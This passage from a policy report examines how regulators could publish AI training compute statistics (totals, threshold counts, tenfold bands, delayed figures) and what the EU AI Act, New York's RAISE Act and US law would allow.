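All three totals pass at p = 10, but someone who saw only the totals would think the frontier moved faster in the year when it did not move at all.

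Totals are more useful over longer periods. Suppose the total grows fivefold in a year. If the leader's share falls from 50% to 40%, its compute has grown fourfold, and if its share rises from 40% to 50%, its compute has grown 6.25-fold. That range is about as wide as Epoch AI's estimate of recent growth. If the same change in share took four years, with the total still growing fivefold a year, the leader's compute would have grown between 4.7-fold and 5.3-fold a year. A published total could confirm a long trend at the frontier, but it would be a poor way to detect a recent slowdown.

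An average would be closer to the frontier if the regulator left out smaller models. Kumar and Manning forecast a median of about seven new models a year within a factor of roughly three of the largest. The average for that group would be at least about a third of the largest run. But the seven models might come from only three or four developers, and the regulator would have to test the average for confidentiality by developer, not by model.

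### Six possible releases

A regulator could publish statistics other than a total. The table applies the five tests for a usable trend to six kinds of release, assuming that every large developer reports to the regulator under one counting rule.

| Release | Model and date | Size | Stable definition | All large developers | Known error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly count above several thresholds | Year only | A range for the largest run | A small change matters only near a threshold | Yes | Small, except near a threshold |
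| Total | Year only | Combined size only | A change needs one year counted both ways | Yes | The regulator can state it |
| Growth index | Year only | Growth only | A change needs one year counted both ways | Yes, if the same developers report each year | The regulator can state it |
| Tenfold band for each model | Yes | Within a factor of ten | A small change matters only near the edge of a band | Yes | Small, except near the edge of a band |
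| Exact figure for each model, after a delay | Yes, but late | Yes | Readers can see which rule applied | Yes | The reporting margin, such as 30% |
| Access for approved researchers | Researchers only | Researchers only | Researchers can adjust for changes | Researchers can look for gaps | Researchers can estimate it |

Counting the models above each of several thresholds, such as 10^25, 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP, would be more useful than counting those above a single threshold, because the highest threshold passed would show the size of the largest run to within a factor of ten. If that threshold rose by three tenfold steps in four years, the largest run could have grown by a factor of between 3.2 and 10 a year, which is less precise than outside estimates. Adding a threshold midway (on a log scale) between each pair would narrow the range. A rise of six of these smaller steps over the same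 period would mean growth by a factor of between 4.2 and 7.5 a year.

With a model registry like the one proposed in *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024), anyone could count the registered models but not sort them by size. Under the proposal, national governments would collect each model's size, training compute and data, and at first keep nearly all of it confidential. The public could look up only whether a developer had registered a particular model.

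Cloud companies, rather than developers, could report compute use. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) describes how governments could gather aggregated, anonymised data from these companies, partly to design policies against unequal access to compute. The data would show national trends in compute use, but would mix training with other work unless the companies reported the two separately. Few cloud companies can support frontier training, so publishing their total could reveal individual companies' figures, just as a total from a few developers could.

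A regulator could publish a growth index, which sets the first year's total at 100 and reports later years relative to it. Rivals cannot subtract their own compute from an index unless they know the actual total for some year. Once they learn one year's total, they can work out all the others. An index of the largest run would not conceal that run's size, because the starting point is public. If a regulator reported that the largest run had grown fourfold since Grok 4, anyone could multiply 5 × 10^26 by four.

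Companies could compile an index without a regulator. In an August 2026 report on automated AI research, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, called for AI companies and industry bodies to voluntarily disclose how fast each company's models are improving and how it divides its compute among different kinds of training, other research and serving users. IFP would measure the sources of progress in "effective compute", which also counts improvements in algorithms and data. An index in that unit could keep rising even if training compute stopped growing, so it would have to be separate from a compute trend.

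Developers would need to take some care when compiling an aggregate compute statistic. In *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, Belfield (2025) warns that competition law may be a problem if rivals exchange sensitive information privately, and suggests going through a third party or a government.

Publishing a tenfold band of training compute for each named model would let readers chart compute over time across the whole industry, including the frontier. The chart would show when the largest run entered a new band, which would happen about every seventeen months if compute grew fivefold a year. Article 119 of REACH, the EU's chemicals law, is a precedent. It requires the European Chemicals Agency to publish the band of annual tonnage for a registered substance, such as 10 to 100 or 100 to 1,000 tonnes, unless a company persuades the agency that publication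 could harm commercial interests. The top band for chemicals is open-ended. A compute scale with an open-ended top band would need new bands regularly, or every frontier model would end up in the top one, as has happened with the EU's size bands for training text.

**Exact figures after a delay.** Several proposals would release compute figures much sooner than a trend series needs:

- Belfield suggests that companies could share the expected compute of a frontier run before it starts, either publicly or only with trusted bodies such as their home governments. The paper does not choose between these, but says that companies' commercial interests must be weighed against the public benefit.
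- A forum post, *Publicly disclosing compute expenditure daily*, proposes that each lab publish audited totals for training and for running models roughly every day. The aim is to keep one lab from pulling far ahead of the others.
- *AI 2040 transparency plan* would make almost all training runs and experiments public immediately, as part of an imagined agreement between the United States and China.

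These authors want speed because they hope to prepare governments, restrain a race or enforce a treaty. A trend series can be published later, within limits. One year of official totals would measure growth as precisely as about 2.6 years of "Confident" outside estimates. If the regulator withheld each figure for two years, its growth rate would be available after three years, later than the outsiders'. With a one-year delay, it would be available about seven months before theirs. If outsiders could make only "Likely" estimates, they would need more than five years to match that precision, so publishing official totals even after a two-year delay would be worthwhile.

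Some statistical agencies let approved researchers study confidential records in a secure setting and check their results before release. Researchers with this kind of access could publish a growth rate fitted to all the large models, or the average error in outside estimates, but not the leading developer's figure. The average error would let Epoch AI correct its whole series without learning any individual total.

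In 2024, IAPS asked the US Bureau of Industry and Security to give outside evaluators, civil society and other public bodies a role in the reporting process, though that role would not necessarily include access to the data. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points to an existing two-level arrangement in the commitments AI companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit. These commitments emphasize public transparency, with further detail for trusted actors, including home governments. Independent researchers could be added to that group.

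### Whether publication would harm developers

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) praised the norm of publishing compute figures but left open who should see detailed compute accounts. It predicted that companies would balance openness against commercial secrecy, and the largest developers have since chosen secrecy.

Developers' best argument for confidentiality is that a compute total helps rivals infer costs and capabilities, as Belfield acknowledges. The cost concern seems weaker than it was. A known total still leaves the cost of a run uncertain by a factor of nearly five, and Anthropic's prospectus now gives the company's actual spending on compute. The capabilities concern is strong before release, when rivals could use the total to predict how good a model will be and change their own plans, but after release they can test the model itself.

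A total can also reveal something about methods. If two models perform equally well and one took a third of the compute, the other developer learns that a more efficient method exists and is worth looking for, but not what it is. An itemised report that separated pre-training from reinforcement learning would reveal considerably more. McKernon and colleagues class a model's size, compute, training data and algorithms as details that could give rivals an advantage or intensify a race between developers. That worry is fair for the full set of details, but much less so for a compute total reported only as a tenfold band.

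The other argument for secrecy is that developers will be less candid with regulators if they expect publication. Nobody appears to have tested this for compute, and the evidence from elsewhere is mixed. Most eligible data centres failed to report to the EU even under a strict secrecy clause, while large American emitters have reported for years knowing that the figures would be public. Candour probably matters more when developers describe a model's risks than when they report a number that an inspector can check against logs.

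A regulator can therefore treat the two differently. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) weigh the benefits and risks of disclosure separately for four categories of information. They intend the results for both public documents and private reports to regulators. MIRI (2024), a research institute concerned with risks from advanced AI, told the US Bureau of Industry and Security that reported information was extremely sensitive, but that this was no reason to accept insufficient reporting.

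Supporters of publication can point out that outsiders already estimate training compute. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) argues that frontier-scale data centres are too large to hide from satellites and power-grid monitoring. But estimates for recent closed models are still rough, so rivals would learn something new from an exact figure, and the public would value it for the same reason. Publishing only a range spanning a factor of ten would add little to what a well-informed rival can already guess.

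IFP argues that most or all frontier companies in the United States and China probably already understand industry-level technical metrics. If so, keeping these metrics secret mainly keeps the public uninformed. IFP's claim is plausible for general facts about how compute improves models, but less so for the size of a particular company's latest training run.

A training compute figure should become less sensitive with age. If frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, a two-year-old frontier run is one twenty-fifth the size of a new one, and rivals have long since moved to larger runs. Developers have still not released their old figures. OpenAI, for example, does not appear to have published a total for GPT-4, more than three and a half years after its release. But this is weak evidence that the number still has commercial value, because the company loses nothing by staying silent.

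Some advocates of transparency do not ask for compute figures. FAI's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* favours disclosing the capabilities of models in development over forcing companies to reveal proprietary details. The public would learn more about what is coming, but not whether progress came from larger training runs or better methods. IFP considers the commercial concerns manageable but opposes a legal mandate for this kind of information. A voluntary scheme would probably miss the companies that matter most to the trend, because they disclose the least now.

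### What existing law would allow

The EU and New York are the most promising places to start, because the EU's AI Office already has the power to obtain compute totals and New York's new office could probably require them.

| Release | EU AI Act | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Count above several thresholds | Probably allowed | Probably allowed, once the office collects totals |
| Total or growth index that protects each developer | Probably allowed | Probably allowed, once the office collects totals |
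| Tenfold band for each model | Arguable; an amendment would settle it | Arguable; developers could claim trade secrecy |
| Exact figure after a delay | Needs consent or an amendment | Probably needs consent or an amendment |
| Access for approved researchers | Possible for experts helping the AI Office; others probably need an amendment | Unclear; the office would need secure terms of access |

In the EU, the Commission could try to add compute bands to its list of models with systemic risk, because the AI Act doesn't specify what an entry must contain. If figures were to be published after a delay, the Act's deletion rule could require deleting them before their release date. An amendment would have to let the AI Office keep compute totals for statistics, as well as permit their publication.

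EU trade statistics offer a model for such an amendment. Standard disclosure rules would have withheld a very large share of the detailed trade tables, according to the *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control*, so EU law protects only companies that request confidentiality. The statistical agency withholds a figure if the largest contributor has requested it and accounts for more than a set share of the total. The biggest AI developers would probably all make requests, but they would have to give the regulator enough information to judge each one.

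California would have to amend SB 53 before it could collect compute totals, and Illinois has a weaker legal basis than New York for requiring them.

A new survey under section 705 of the US Defense Production Act would again need a presidential finding before officials could release individual companies' answers, and perhaps even aggregates. The Census Bureau could probably add a question on compute to a business survey. Its confidentiality law would let it publish a total that didn't reveal any one company's answer, but not figures for named companies, however old.

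As IFP describes it, the FRONTIER Act, now before Congress, would require developers to send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, and to report critical incidents within 72 hours. Neither requirement covers training compute, so the Act would not fill the gap in public data unless Congress added a duty to report compute and permission to publish the results.
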